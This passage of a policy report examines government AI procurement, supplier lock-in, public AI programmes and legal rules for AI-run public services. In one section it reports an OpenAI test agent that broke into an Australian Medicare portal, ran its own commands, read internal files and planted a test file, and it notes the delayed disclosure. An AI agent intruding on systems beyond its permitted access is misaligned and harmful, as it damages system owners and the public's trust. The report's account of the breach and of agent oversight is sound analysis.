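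The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers similar rights by law. A customer can leave with no more than two months' notice, and from January 2027 providers may no longer charge for the switch itself. These rights help most with moving stored data. A city would still have to rewrite the instructions for its AI agents, retest them and retrain its staff, which may cost more.

An agency that already runs part of its work on a second supplier's model has paid much of the cost of switching in advance. It can move work gradually, and its threat to leave is believable because it has done so before. The Pentagon's agreements with eight other companies had this effect, but no general law requires agencies to use more than one AI supplier. Using two means paying for integration and testing twice, and perhaps getting a smaller volume discount. If keeping the second supplier connected cost $200,000 a year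 and lowered the first supplier's price from $1.5 million to $1 million, the agency would save $300,000 a year overall.

But an agency with two contracts may still depend on one AI supplier. If it buys one tool from Palantir and another from Microsoft, both might rely on Claude and could fail together. Agencies can learn of this through the contract clauses that implement FASCSA exclusions, which may require contractors to report where they use an excluded product. Those reports come only after the government has excluded a supplier. An agency planning a backup would need the same information before it signed, and every supplier would have to keep it up to date as it changed models.

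**Documentation and audit rights.** M-26-04 requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, agencies are to make compliance a condition of payment and may end a contract for default if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. A company that resells another company's model may have to disclose the filters and instructions it adds. The Pentagon's version gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written complaint about a model's output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

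These terms make an agency's threat to end a contract more credible, and the documents could help it compare suppliers. However, truthfulness and neutrality are hard to measure, so officials have wide discretion over which outputs to complain about. They could use that discretion to fix a model that gives wrong answers about benefits, or to punish a company whose politics they dislike. In M-26-04, the White House also used contract terms to set policy on what government chatbots may say, which is a clear example of what Goodwin and Salem describe.

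The EU model clauses cover more, including risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and the buyer's right to audit the supplier. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Audits help an agency switch suppliers if an alternative exists, because an agency that can't tell whether a rival's system works as well as its own is unlikely to risk moving. The clauses leave price and liability to the main contract. A city that wants to use the clauses has to persuade the supplier to accept them, and a large AI company with standard terms can refuse one city, so cities have a reason to ask together. The city would also need people who can understand what an audit finds, and governments have hired few of them.

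**Terms on permitted uses.** The GSA's draft clause would extend the Pentagon's demand to civilian purchases by giving the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. This would help an agency whose supplier disliked a lawful use, such as a fraud investigation, because the supplier could no longer use its own policies to block it. The clause would not lower the price, and it could reduce the number of bidders, since a company that objects as strongly as Anthropic did might not sell to the government at all. With fewer bidders, the rival's price in the formula would probably rise.

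Goodwin and Salem want Congress to legislate on the hardest uses of AI, which include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. They propose either barring contractors from supplying AI for these two uses or requiring the Pentagon to certify that it doesn't use purchased AI for them. They model this on Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, which restricts purchases from certain Chinese companies. After Congress passed it, the Pentagon, the GSA and NASA, which jointly write the federal purchasing regulations, issued detailed rules. Goodwin and Salem favour this procedure because it involves career staff and public comment.

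A law like this would deliberately limit the agency's ability to turn to another supplier when one refuses. When Anthropic refused to allow surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon could look for a supplier that would. If the law barred every contractor from supplying AI for that purpose, a company that refused would not lose business to one that agreed. The agency would lose flexibility, and Congress might ban something useful or fail to foresee a new danger. People who think elected officials should direct the military without detailed limits from Congress would see the lost flexibility as a serious drawback, while people worried about government misuse of AI would see it as the main benefit.

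The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for binding limits in the defence bill for 2027. A milder bipartisan Senate bill would require new reporting about large AI contractors and offer them voluntary guidance, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The reporting might reveal where the Pentagon depends on one company, but it wouldn't provide an alternative supplier.

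### Measuring the effect on public leverage

M-25-22 requires terms on portability and pricing in federal contracts from solicitations issued since October 2025. To test whether these rules work, researchers could match similar contracts from shortly before and shortly after that date and follow them to renewal. If the rules work, agencies with the newer contracts should pay less relative to what private customers pay for the same service, attract more bids and change suppliers more often. The comparison with private customers' prices is essential because AI prices are falling so quickly that almost any agency could otherwise appear to have bargained well.

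The comparison could be skewed because some agencies may have hurried to buy before the new rules applied, and others may have left out the required terms. M-25-22 also applies when an agency renews or extends an older contract, so the researchers would have to measure prices before the agency rewrote the contract's terms. They would also have to read the contracts, which agencies rarely publish in full.

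A simpler way to test whether exit rights work in practice would be for an agency to move a live service, such as answering questions about food benefits, to its second supplier for one week each year and record the cost, the delay and the number of errors. If the move took two days, the agency could refuse a bad renewal offer, but if it took four months despite a contract full of portability terms, the supplier would probably know that the agency could not easily leave. A government could publish the results without revealing its negotiating limits, and other agencies could use them to decide which exit terms are worth paying for.

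Because leverage affects more than price, researchers could also record which terms agencies asked for, which ones suppliers first refused, and which ended up in the contract. If ordinary agencies began to win audit rights or export terms that suppliers had previously denied them, without threatening a national security designation, that would be good evidence for purchasing rules. If only the Pentagon and the largest central buyers won such terms, the buyers' size would be the likelier explanation, and smaller public bodies would gain more by buying together than by copying the clauses.

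## Proposals for publicly owned AI capacity

Purchasing rules can make it easier for a public body to leave an AI supplier, but the body still needs an alternative. Advocates of public AI want governments to provide one. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier (2024) calls for a public option that would counterbalance corporate AI without replacing it. Most government programmes so far buy, borrow or subsidise private capacity, so the public owns less of them than their names suggest.

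### What advocates want to build

In *European Public AI*, a policy brief for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) make proposals for each layer of AI, starting with compute, but warn the EU against stopping there. They argue that if companies use publicly funded data centres to train closed models, public money will deepen Europe's dependence on those companies. They also doubt that Europe has enough customers for data centres designed around a few giant training runs, because Mistral is its only leading developer of frontier models. They would rather the centres served many smaller users, including public bodies, and offered storage, ready-made software and technical help along with the chips.

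One proposal for data is a commons, a shared collection that trusted institutions look after. Between 2021 and 2024 the EU spent €336 million on 14 "data spaces", where organisations in the same sector can share data voluntarily, but these were not designed to supply training data. A commons would create datasets for particular public needs and stop companies from taking the data without giving anything back.

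The models would be fully open. Developers would publish the code, the trained parameters and, where possible, the training data, so that others could check a model or build a new version of it. *Public AI*, a 2025 Bertelsmann white paper (separate from the OECD-hosted essay of the same title), says there should always be at least one fully open model with abilities close to those of the best proprietary ones. Smaller models would handle specialised jobs such as translation.

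In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue that open-source AI needs public institutions to keep models available, because publishing a model is not enough to make it useful to most people. Anyone can run ordinary open-source software on a laptop, they note, but a large AI model needs compute, further training and oversight that only a few organisations can provide. A school that wants to use a free model may therefore end up renting it from a large cloud company. One alternative is public hosting, in which a public body runs open models and lets others use them online.

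Advocates also want governments to employ more AI specialists. Sitaraman argues in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that these specialists could build public systems and judge what companies offer, which would help agencies avoid bad contracts.

### How the main proposals differ

The Public AI Network's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) starts from the idea that societies can create AI as well as consume it. It calls for public access, public accountability and a guarantee that public systems will remain public goods. Later proposals are more specific about what to build.

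Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) summarises the most ambitious proposal, a plan by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle for countries such as Canada, Japan and the larger European states to jointly found a frontier AI laboratory. The plan follows the example of Airbus, which European governments backed in the 1960s because no single European company could compete with Boeing.

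| Proposal | Aim | Who would own or run it | Main expense | Why it should work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI Network, 2024 | AI that societies create for themselves | Public institutions | Long-term upkeep of shared systems | People can hold public systems to account |
| *Public AI*, 2025 | At least one fully open model near the frontier | Many organisations, coordinated by new public institutions | Compute and skilled staff | Anyone can build on the open model |
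| *European Public AI*, 2026 | A family of open European models for public needs | EU-backed bodies under democratic control | Compute | Public demand directs the investment |
| *An Airbus for AI*, 2025 | A frontier laboratory for countries outside the US and China | Several governments with private partners | Training frontier models | Pooling money gives them enough scale |
| Tan and colleagues, 2025 | Open models that people can actually use | Public institutions that host models | Running models for users | Open models stop depending on companies to run them |

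Airbus is an imperfect precedent because an airliner can sell for decades, while a frontier model falls behind within months, so the governments would have to keep paying for new models. They would also have to agree quickly, which European governments have found hard even for data centres.

The other proposals could begin with much less money. France committed €32 million to scikit-learn, a widely used free software library for machine learning. OpenEuroLLM, a three-year project to build open models in many European languages, received nearly €40 million, about one percent of the minimum cost of one AI gigafactory, the EU's name for a very large AI data centre.

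### Four ways to obtain public AI

Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, compared government programmes around the world and identified four approaches.

| Approach | How it works | Current programme | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Companies supply AI through contracts, subsidies or donations | The US National AI Research Resource | The government depends more on its suppliers and learns less itself |
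| Networked collaboration | The government funds universities and research institutes, which run the systems | The US regional AI hubs | It mainly serves researchers |
| State-corporate fusion | The state invests in AI companies or controls them | G42's data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi | Public benefit is hard to tell from private gain |
| Public options | A public body runs a service alongside private ones | Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure | It needs skilled staff and steady funding |

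Outsourcing is the fastest way for the government to get AI capacity because private companies already have the machines. But Sitaraman and Parek think it could entrench the dominant firms, which could then charge the government more.

The regional hubs would spread the cost across a network of partners. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the $100 million programme in August 2026 and plans to support up to ten hubs. NSF will pay mainly for coordination and training, while states, universities, philanthropists and companies contribute to the computing. The hubs could benefit science, but a supercomputer that only researchers can use would be of little help to a city benefits office.

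State-corporate fusion requires a government that already has strong control over business. In the United Arab Emirates, members of the royal families both invest in AI projects and head government agencies that influence AI policy. Democracies are instead debating whether to take smaller public stakes in private AI firms.

Japan's system is the closest of the four to what Schneier asks for. Both researchers and companies can use it, although it is small compared with private systems.

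Sitaraman and Parek call a programme public AI if a government leads it, even when companies own every machine. Tarkowski and Sieker also require open access and a public mission. A large government programme could therefore meet the first definition but do little to help a public body that wants to leave its supplier.

### What exists in 2026

| Programme | Capacity | Money | Status in late 2026 |
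|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Government and donated compute, used by about 900 research teams and educators since 2024 | $35 million over five years for its operations centre | Changing from a pilot to a lasting service |
| EU AI factories | 19 sites, with up to 25,000 chips planned for the largest | EU and national funds | EU has selected all 19 |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to seven sites | Up to €10 billion in public money, of which the EU has committed €1 billion | Accepting bids |
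| UK AI Research Resource | Supercomputers at Bristol and Cambridge | £500 million for the first stage | In use |
| Switzerland's Apertus | Open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters | Public research funding | Free to download |
| California's CalCompute | None | None yet | Awaiting a plan and funding |

**United States.** The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to compute, data and models. The operations centre's $35 million will pay for coordination, training and a national website, according to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. Much of the capacity comes from more than 25 private partners, which include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. One of them, Voltage Park, promised a million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, NSF announced. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is equivalent to running about 114 chips for a year:

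1,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 114

The gift is valuable to university researchers, but Anthropic alone was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in December 2025.

NAIRR is also not established in law. It continued after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and a bipartisan Senate bill would make it permanent, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. Until Congress passes such a bill, the government could end the programme and the partners could stop donating.

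**European Union.** Gigafactories have become central to Europe's plans for technological independence, but under the current rules private consortia would build and run them. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU promises to buy computing time once a site is running, worth up to 17 percent of the cost of its computing equipment, and member states must at least match this. The companies pay for construction in advance, knowing they will have one reliable customer. In Sitaraman and Parek's terms, this is mostly outsourced provision.

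The planned sites vary in size. According to Sofokleous10's *Η Ελλάδα στις χώρες που διεκδικούν τα AI gigafactories της ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, the EU wants four with 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three with 40,000 to 100,000. The lower figures seem to describe the first phase and the higher ones the second, because bidders have to multiply their capacity by 2.5 to 3 between the two. If so, the seven sites would start with 220,000 chips and grow to 600,000:

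(4 × 25,000) + (3 × 40,000) = 220,000

(4 × 75,000) + (3 × 100,000) = 600,000

The EU has committed money only for the first phase. The other €4 billion of its planned contribution depends on a post-2027 budget that governments have not yet agreed on.

The timetable for the EU's AI gigafactories has also slipped. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but the deadline for the larger sites moved to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bidders for the smaller sites have until 4 February 2027. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, called an earlier delay "very regrettable" in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) and said member states had asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts. The sites have up to 18 months after signing to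 begin operating, so the first may not open until late 2028.

Potential bidders also doubt that they will find enough customers. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* cites industry experts who say that few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. They put demand at roughly 30 percent for training and 70 percent for running models, but the rules require an even split. A senior Commission official told reporters that users already fill Europe's existing machines. Both claims could be true, since researchers may queue for subsidised machines while few companies will pay full price.

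If European demand is too low, the rules allow hyperscalers to become major customers and keep control of the services they run there. Open Future sees this as contradictory, because the programme is meant to reduce Europe's dependence on the same companies. Europe could still get more data centres, but the arrangement would not give a city an independent supplier of AI models.

The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, which scientists use for work such as climate modelling and medical research. Its history shows that elections can disrupt plans for public computing. After taking office in 2024, the Labour government cancelled about $1.7 billion of planned technology projects, including computing for AI. In January 2025 it promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. Researchers had no claim to the cancelled machines,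 unlike a company renting compute from a commercial supplier, which could enforce its contract.

**Switzerland.** Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They trained it on a public supercomputer and published its parameters, its code and detailed information about its training data, which makes it far more open than most open-weight models. It was well behind the best closed models when it came out, so it meets Bertelsmann's goal for openness but not for capability.

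**California.** *CA SB53*, a 2025 state law, would create a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and deliver the plan by 1 January 2027. These provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. The state's universities and colleges have made more progress by running open-weight models on computers they already control.

### One public programme against one company

The EU's gigafactories are the largest of these programmes. If the EU and its member states eventually spend the full €10 billion, their total over several years will be roughly a quarter of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The firm commitment is €1 billion from the EU, matched by member states, which would cover about three weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

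Comparing chips makes the gap look smaller, because private partners pay for most of each gigafactory. Suppose each new chip does the work of three H100s. The 220,000 chips in the first phase would then equal 660,000 H100s, a little over half of what Anthropic was using in December 2025. If public authorities received computing time in proportion to their maximum contribution, they would control about a third of that:

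660,000 × 0.34 ≈ 224,000

This is about a fifth of Anthropic's compute in 2025, shared among 18 countries, and it would become available around three years later, when the leading companies will have far more. The shared compute could still be plenty for running translation, advice and case-handling services, which need much less than training a frontier model.

### Scale, suppliers and skills

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood (2024) objects that many advocates don't understand the industry they want to compete with. He worked on US government supercomputers as a contractor and now works in AI infrastructure. He directs most of his criticism at Sitaraman's national security paper.

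Lockwood thinks it makes no sense for governments to train frontier models in parallel with companies, because the cost is too high even for a government. The gigafactory figures support this view, and they are a serious problem for the Airbus plan and for Sitaraman's proposal that government staff build frontier models to study their safety. Lockwood would instead have officials work with the companies on safety, although the officials would then depend on the companies for access.

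The objection is weaker against plans for public hosting. Lockwood notes that the public benefits cited by advocates, such as better services for veterans, come from applications, while most of the cost is in the underlying infrastructure. He means this as a criticism, but it is also a good reason for a government to skip frontier training and spend its money on applications that run on existing open models.

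Publicly owned computers still contain technology from private suppliers. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to make sure gigafactories can get chips. In Britain, Dawn's designers chose Intel chips partly to avoid depending on Nvidia's software, but the larger Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips. Lockwood sees nothing wrong with such partnerships, pointing out that the US Energy Department and NSF have relied on contractors for decades and still built excellent research computers.

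Tarkowski and Sieker agree that complete independence is neither realistic nor desirable. They want Europe to be able to keep critical services running in a crisis, so the type of dependence matters. If Nvidia stopped selling to a public computing centre, the centre's existing chips would keep working for years, but access to a rented model can end within hours, as it did for Anthropic's best models in June 2026 after the US export order. An open model on public machines would protect an agency against that, even if every chip came from one company.

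Lockwood also asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical product from the government over a political disagreement, and could not imagine a successful company doing so. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a partial example, because Anthropic refused to supply Claude for two uses but the government ended the rest of the relationship.

Lockwood's most persuasive objection is that governments would struggle to hire and keep AI experts. Sitaraman expects a public AI programme to attract "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood replies that you can't "go down to the local Walmart and just buy AI expertise". Governments could train their own specialists, but many would leave once they learned what companies pay. To compete, an agency might have to pay an engineer more than the president earns. Slow decisions would also put off ambitious people, and a budget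 dispute in Congress could leave expensive machines idle.

The National Science Foundation, which runs the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), lost more than 500 employees in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. If the government struggles to keep its existing staff, it is unlikely to build a frontier AI laboratory from scratch.

Running an existing model takes fewer rare skills than training a new one. At the University of California, San Diego, the IT department and the supercomputing centre built TritonGPT, a chatbot platform that the university controls. The university has since licensed or shared parts of its work to help other campuses make their own, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). Sharing lets one capable team support many institutions that could never hire such a team themselves.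 But San Diego already had a major supercomputing centre, which most cities lack.

### How good a public alternative has to be

Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said in January 2026 that companies' spending would price her agency out of the best computing capacity. She thought researchers could manage with the next level down if they stayed within "shooting distance" of the top. Otherwise they could test new ideas but not develop them at full scale. Tarkowski and Sieker also say that matching the strongest commercial models may be neither feasible nor desirable, but they want public models to stay at or near the frontier.

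A public body that simply needs a service can use a weaker model, within limits. In the earlier example of switching suppliers, a rival charged $1 million a year and moving cost the equivalent of $200,000 a year, so the present supplier could charge up to $1.2 million. Now suppose a public service that runs an open model offers the same work for $600,000. It makes more mistakes, and staff have to correct them:

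highest price = public price + cost of extra mistakes + yearly cost of moving

If the extra mistakes cost $200,000 a year, the most the supplier can charge falls to $1 million:

$0.6 million + $0.2 million + $0.2 million = $1 million

If the public service's extra mistakes cost $500,000 a year, the price limit based on that service is $1.3 million. The private rival is then the better alternative, and the public service has no effect on the price. In this example, the public service affects the price only if its extra mistakes cost less than $400,000 a year. A model eight to ten months behind the frontier could easily be good enough for drafting routine letters, but its mistakes might cost too much in complicated benefit cases.

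The public service also needs spare capacity for new customers. If it could serve only ten of a supplier's thousand city customers, the supplier could risk losing those ten and keep its prices high for the rest. A government that wants bargaining power may therefore gain more from extra capacity to run models than from training a slightly better one. This is another reason to question the EU's requirement that gigafactories devote half their compute to training.

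A public model has to be closer to the frontier when it is used against adversaries, as in computer security. Safety researchers also can't learn everything about the newest models by studying older ones. For these purposes, governments will probably need access to the companies' best models, even if they have AI capacity of their own.

California's public colleges and universities show how hard it is for a public service to compete on price alone. The community college system wants $21 million from the state next year to develop its own AI network, which its proposal says would cost a "fraction" of commercial products. But in November 2026 the University of California (UC) agreed to pay OpenAI just $1.2 million a year for ChatGPT and a coding tool on all ten campuses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC jumps into AI with systemwide OpenAI deal as faculty urge caution* (2026). Under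 UC's previous contract, a basic licence cost at least $10 a month, so the same sum would have covered no more than 10,000 people for a year:

$1.2 million ÷ ($10 × 12) = 10,000

The new deal covers hundreds of thousands of people. UC had been considering its own alternative, which may have helped it get this price. But OpenAI also has rivals and wants students as future customers, and nothing published so far shows which factor mattered most. The fee covers only basic models, and UC must pay extra for more advanced ones.

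At that price, $21 million would pay for the UC deal for more than 17 years. The community colleges serve more students, and they want better privacy and less dependence on one company. Craig Hayward, who advises them on AI, admits that university-run systems are less intuitive and require more skill to use. The colleges' case would be much stronger if commercial prices rose. California State University's contracts with OpenAI, worth roughly $56 million, run through 2029. If the community colleges have a working network by then, Cal State could ask what joining would cost.

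## Rules for government services run by AI

A government that uses AI, whether rented or publicly owned, has to decide how much of a service the AI may run by itself. Rules on this mainly protect citizens from wrong or unfair decisions. They also matter for corporate influence, because a company that designs a system that decides benefit claims can affect who gets benefits without lobbying anyone.

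### Who answers for an error

Suppose a woman applies for housing support and an AI system misreads her payslip, so that she seems to earn too much.

If the AI only advises an official, the official makes the decision and must be able to justify it. The woman can ask the official for reasons and appeal in the usual way. The main danger is that a busy official will accept whatever the system recommends, in which case nobody may look at the payslip until she appeals.

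If the AI decides under review, it refuses the claim, and an official checks the refusal either before the letter goes out or after the woman complains. The agency is responsible for the error. Her remedy is to ask a person to review the refusal, which helps only if that person can see the payslip, understand why the system refused the claim, and overturn the decision.

An AI agent that runs a whole benefits service might fetch a claimant's payslip from her employer, wrongly refuse her claim, stop a second benefit that depends on the first and demand repayment. The agency is still responsible to her for all of these actions, though it may be able to recover its losses from the supplier. To contest the result, she would need a record of each step, because she never saw the one where the mistake happened. She would also need someone with the power to pause the repayment while she appeals.

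### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency compared benefit records with tax records to find people it had overpaid, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a total for a year or another long period. Unless the person sent in payslips, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights in that period.

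Take somebody who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and honestly claimed benefits in the second half:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight

The system would calculate that this person had hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The government used this method to claim more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, according to the 2021 Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement.

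The technology worked as intended, but the law did not allow the agency to prove a debt by averaging, and government lawyers had warned of this in 2014. Officials went ahead anyway, dropped most of the checks that staff used to make, and left people to disprove debts that were sometimes years old. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "crude and cruel" in 2023 and put most of the blame on ministers and senior officials.

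The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated parents who claimed childcare benefits as fraudsters, about 26,000 of them by an official estimate in 2020 and well above that by later counts. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Here the technology was partly at fault. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then checked the applications with high scores, but Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that the officials could not see why an application had scored high. The consequences were much worse because the tax authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, a reading the highest administrative court accepted until 2019. Officials had also targeted families by nationality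 without using the model, and they ignored a 2017 memo from one of their own lawyers saying that parents deserved compensation.

Robodebt ran on a simple calculation and the Dutch model only ranked applications, so neither resembled today's AI agents. An agent might have noticed that a person's earnings were irregular and asked for payslips, or it might have sent out wrong demands even faster. Government agencies designed and ran both schemes, so the cases provide little evidence about corporate AI and better support concerns about what governments do with automation.

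### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI was testing an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and found a way to run its own commands on the server. It read internal files and settings, and left a small test file to see whether it could.

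The direct harm was small. The portal holds aggregate statistics on healthcare use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, as Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*. The slow response was more troubling. The government's systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August but told Australia only on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox for security tips. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare first looked at the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company said it had spent the time between discovery and notification checking the facts.

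It is unclear who would answer for such a breach in court. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, urged governments to enforce existing laws before writing new ones. But the police had opened no investigation by November because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Companies did not have to disclose such incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to disclose them.

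The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would create an AI safety regulator and make reporting compulsory. It is also considering making it an offence for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

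Rules for government services run by AI would not have prevented the breach, because no public body was using the agent. A benefits office could follow every rule for its own AI, and an outside company's agent could still read its files.

### The rules on public use of AI

Four sets of rules cover much of what public bodies in Europe and North America do with AI.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires | Who enforces it | Status |
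|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk category for public services | AI that helps decide who receives essential public benefits or services | Risk management, records, human oversight, an assessment of effects on people's rights | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for some suppliers | Applies from 2 December 2027, with older public systems to comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | A legal basis and safeguards, usually including human review | National data protection authorities and courts | In force since 2018 |
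| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal system that makes or supports a decision about somebody | A published impact assessment, notice, an explanation and a way to appeal | Departments themselves, overseen by the Treasury Board | In force since 2019, revised in 2025 |
| M-25-21, a US budget office memorandum | AI output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services | Testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal | Each agency's chief AI officer, who reports to the budget office | Issued in April 2025, with a deadline of April 2026 for existing uses |

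The EU AI Act's high-risk rules are the most detailed of the four, but they do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 because the technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives public bodies extra time for systems already in use. An agency that launches a benefits system in November 2027 could run it until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk rules, unless the system's design changes significantly.

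According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), draft European Commission guidelines require human oversight for high-risk systems but do not accept it as a reason to classify a system as low-risk. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, unless they profile people. A model like the Dutch one, which only chose whom to check, would therefore probably count as high-risk.

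Other public services may fall outside the high-risk category. The 2026 regulation mentions risk-scoring tools for permits and licences as an example of AI systems that can discriminate even though they are not on the high-risk list. The city's building-permit software might therefore be exempt from most of these duties, even if it rejected applications by itself. The regulation does let agencies and suppliers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias, which would make a problem like the one in the Netherlands easier to discover.

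Before an agency first uses a high-risk system, it will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. *Article 27* of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the agency to describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system could harm and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, private companies that provide public services such as healthcare, education or housing have the same duty. The agency sends its results to the national authority but does not have to wait for approval. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that an authority can use these powers only once its member state has set it up.

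Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it seriously affects them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases the person has a right to human review, while a law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make clearer when organisations may automate decisions.

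Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency once seemed able to avoid it by having an official approve every result. The EU's highest court narrowed that loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. Article 22 could therefore apply to an AI system that formally only advises if officials nearly always follow its advice.

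Under **Canada's directive**, a federal department answers a questionnaire about its system, which places the system on one of four impact levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. None of the other three rules ties the degree of automation so directly to the stakes, and an official can easily tell whether an agent may refuse a claim. The directive covers only federal departments, so it does not help somebody in a dispute with a province or a city.

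The US memorandum M-25-21 covers high-impact AI whether or not a person oversees its decisions, and agencies are supposed to stop using any that does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices. But an agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice, for example if following it would create an unacceptable obstacle to the agency's work. The agency has to report waivers to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary of them. Citizens can't sue under the memorandum itself, and a later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

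Canada and the United States thus rely mainly on governments to supervise themselves, which is what failed in Robodebt. The Australian agency shelved legal advice against its method, and it might have shelved an impact assessment too. Publication would have made this harder, because lawyers and journalists could have seen the averaging method before the agency sent its first demands. The EU rules put an outside authority in charge, but member states may decide how far to fine their own public bodies. Such fines also move money from one part of government to another, as when the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 over its use of nationality data.

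### How public bodies oversee agents

All these rules assume that officials can tell what an AI system is doing. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) examined whether public bodies could do this for AI agents. They reviewed the literature and interviewed officials at six German agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal).

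The agencies mostly oversaw technology through separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility. A project team went to these units when something changed, such as the type of data it used, and the units could veto the project. After approval, supervision largely stopped. Relations between the teams and the units were often hostile, and some teams reduced the scope of their projects before showing them to compliance officers. Only one interviewee knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

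Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents would make three existing problems worse:

- **Continuous oversight.** An agent may take thousands of actions a day, so a unit that steps in only when a project changes will miss most of what matters.
- **Knowledge in the right place.** Judging an agent's work takes both technical skill and knowledge of the service, and these usually belong to different people. Staff who use agents would have to become their supervisors, although many are overworked and have had little training.
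- **Coordination.** An agent can use databases from several departments in one task, and each department may assume that another is responsible for the result.

They would remedy this by spreading oversight through the organisation, while a central team coordinates it and keeps some checks for itself. They propose separate monitoring tools for technical teams and for staff who know the service, since these groups rarely work together. Designers should build the controls with the officials who will use them. Oversight should also allow for old computer systems and paper files, with a person taking over where the software can't trace what happened.

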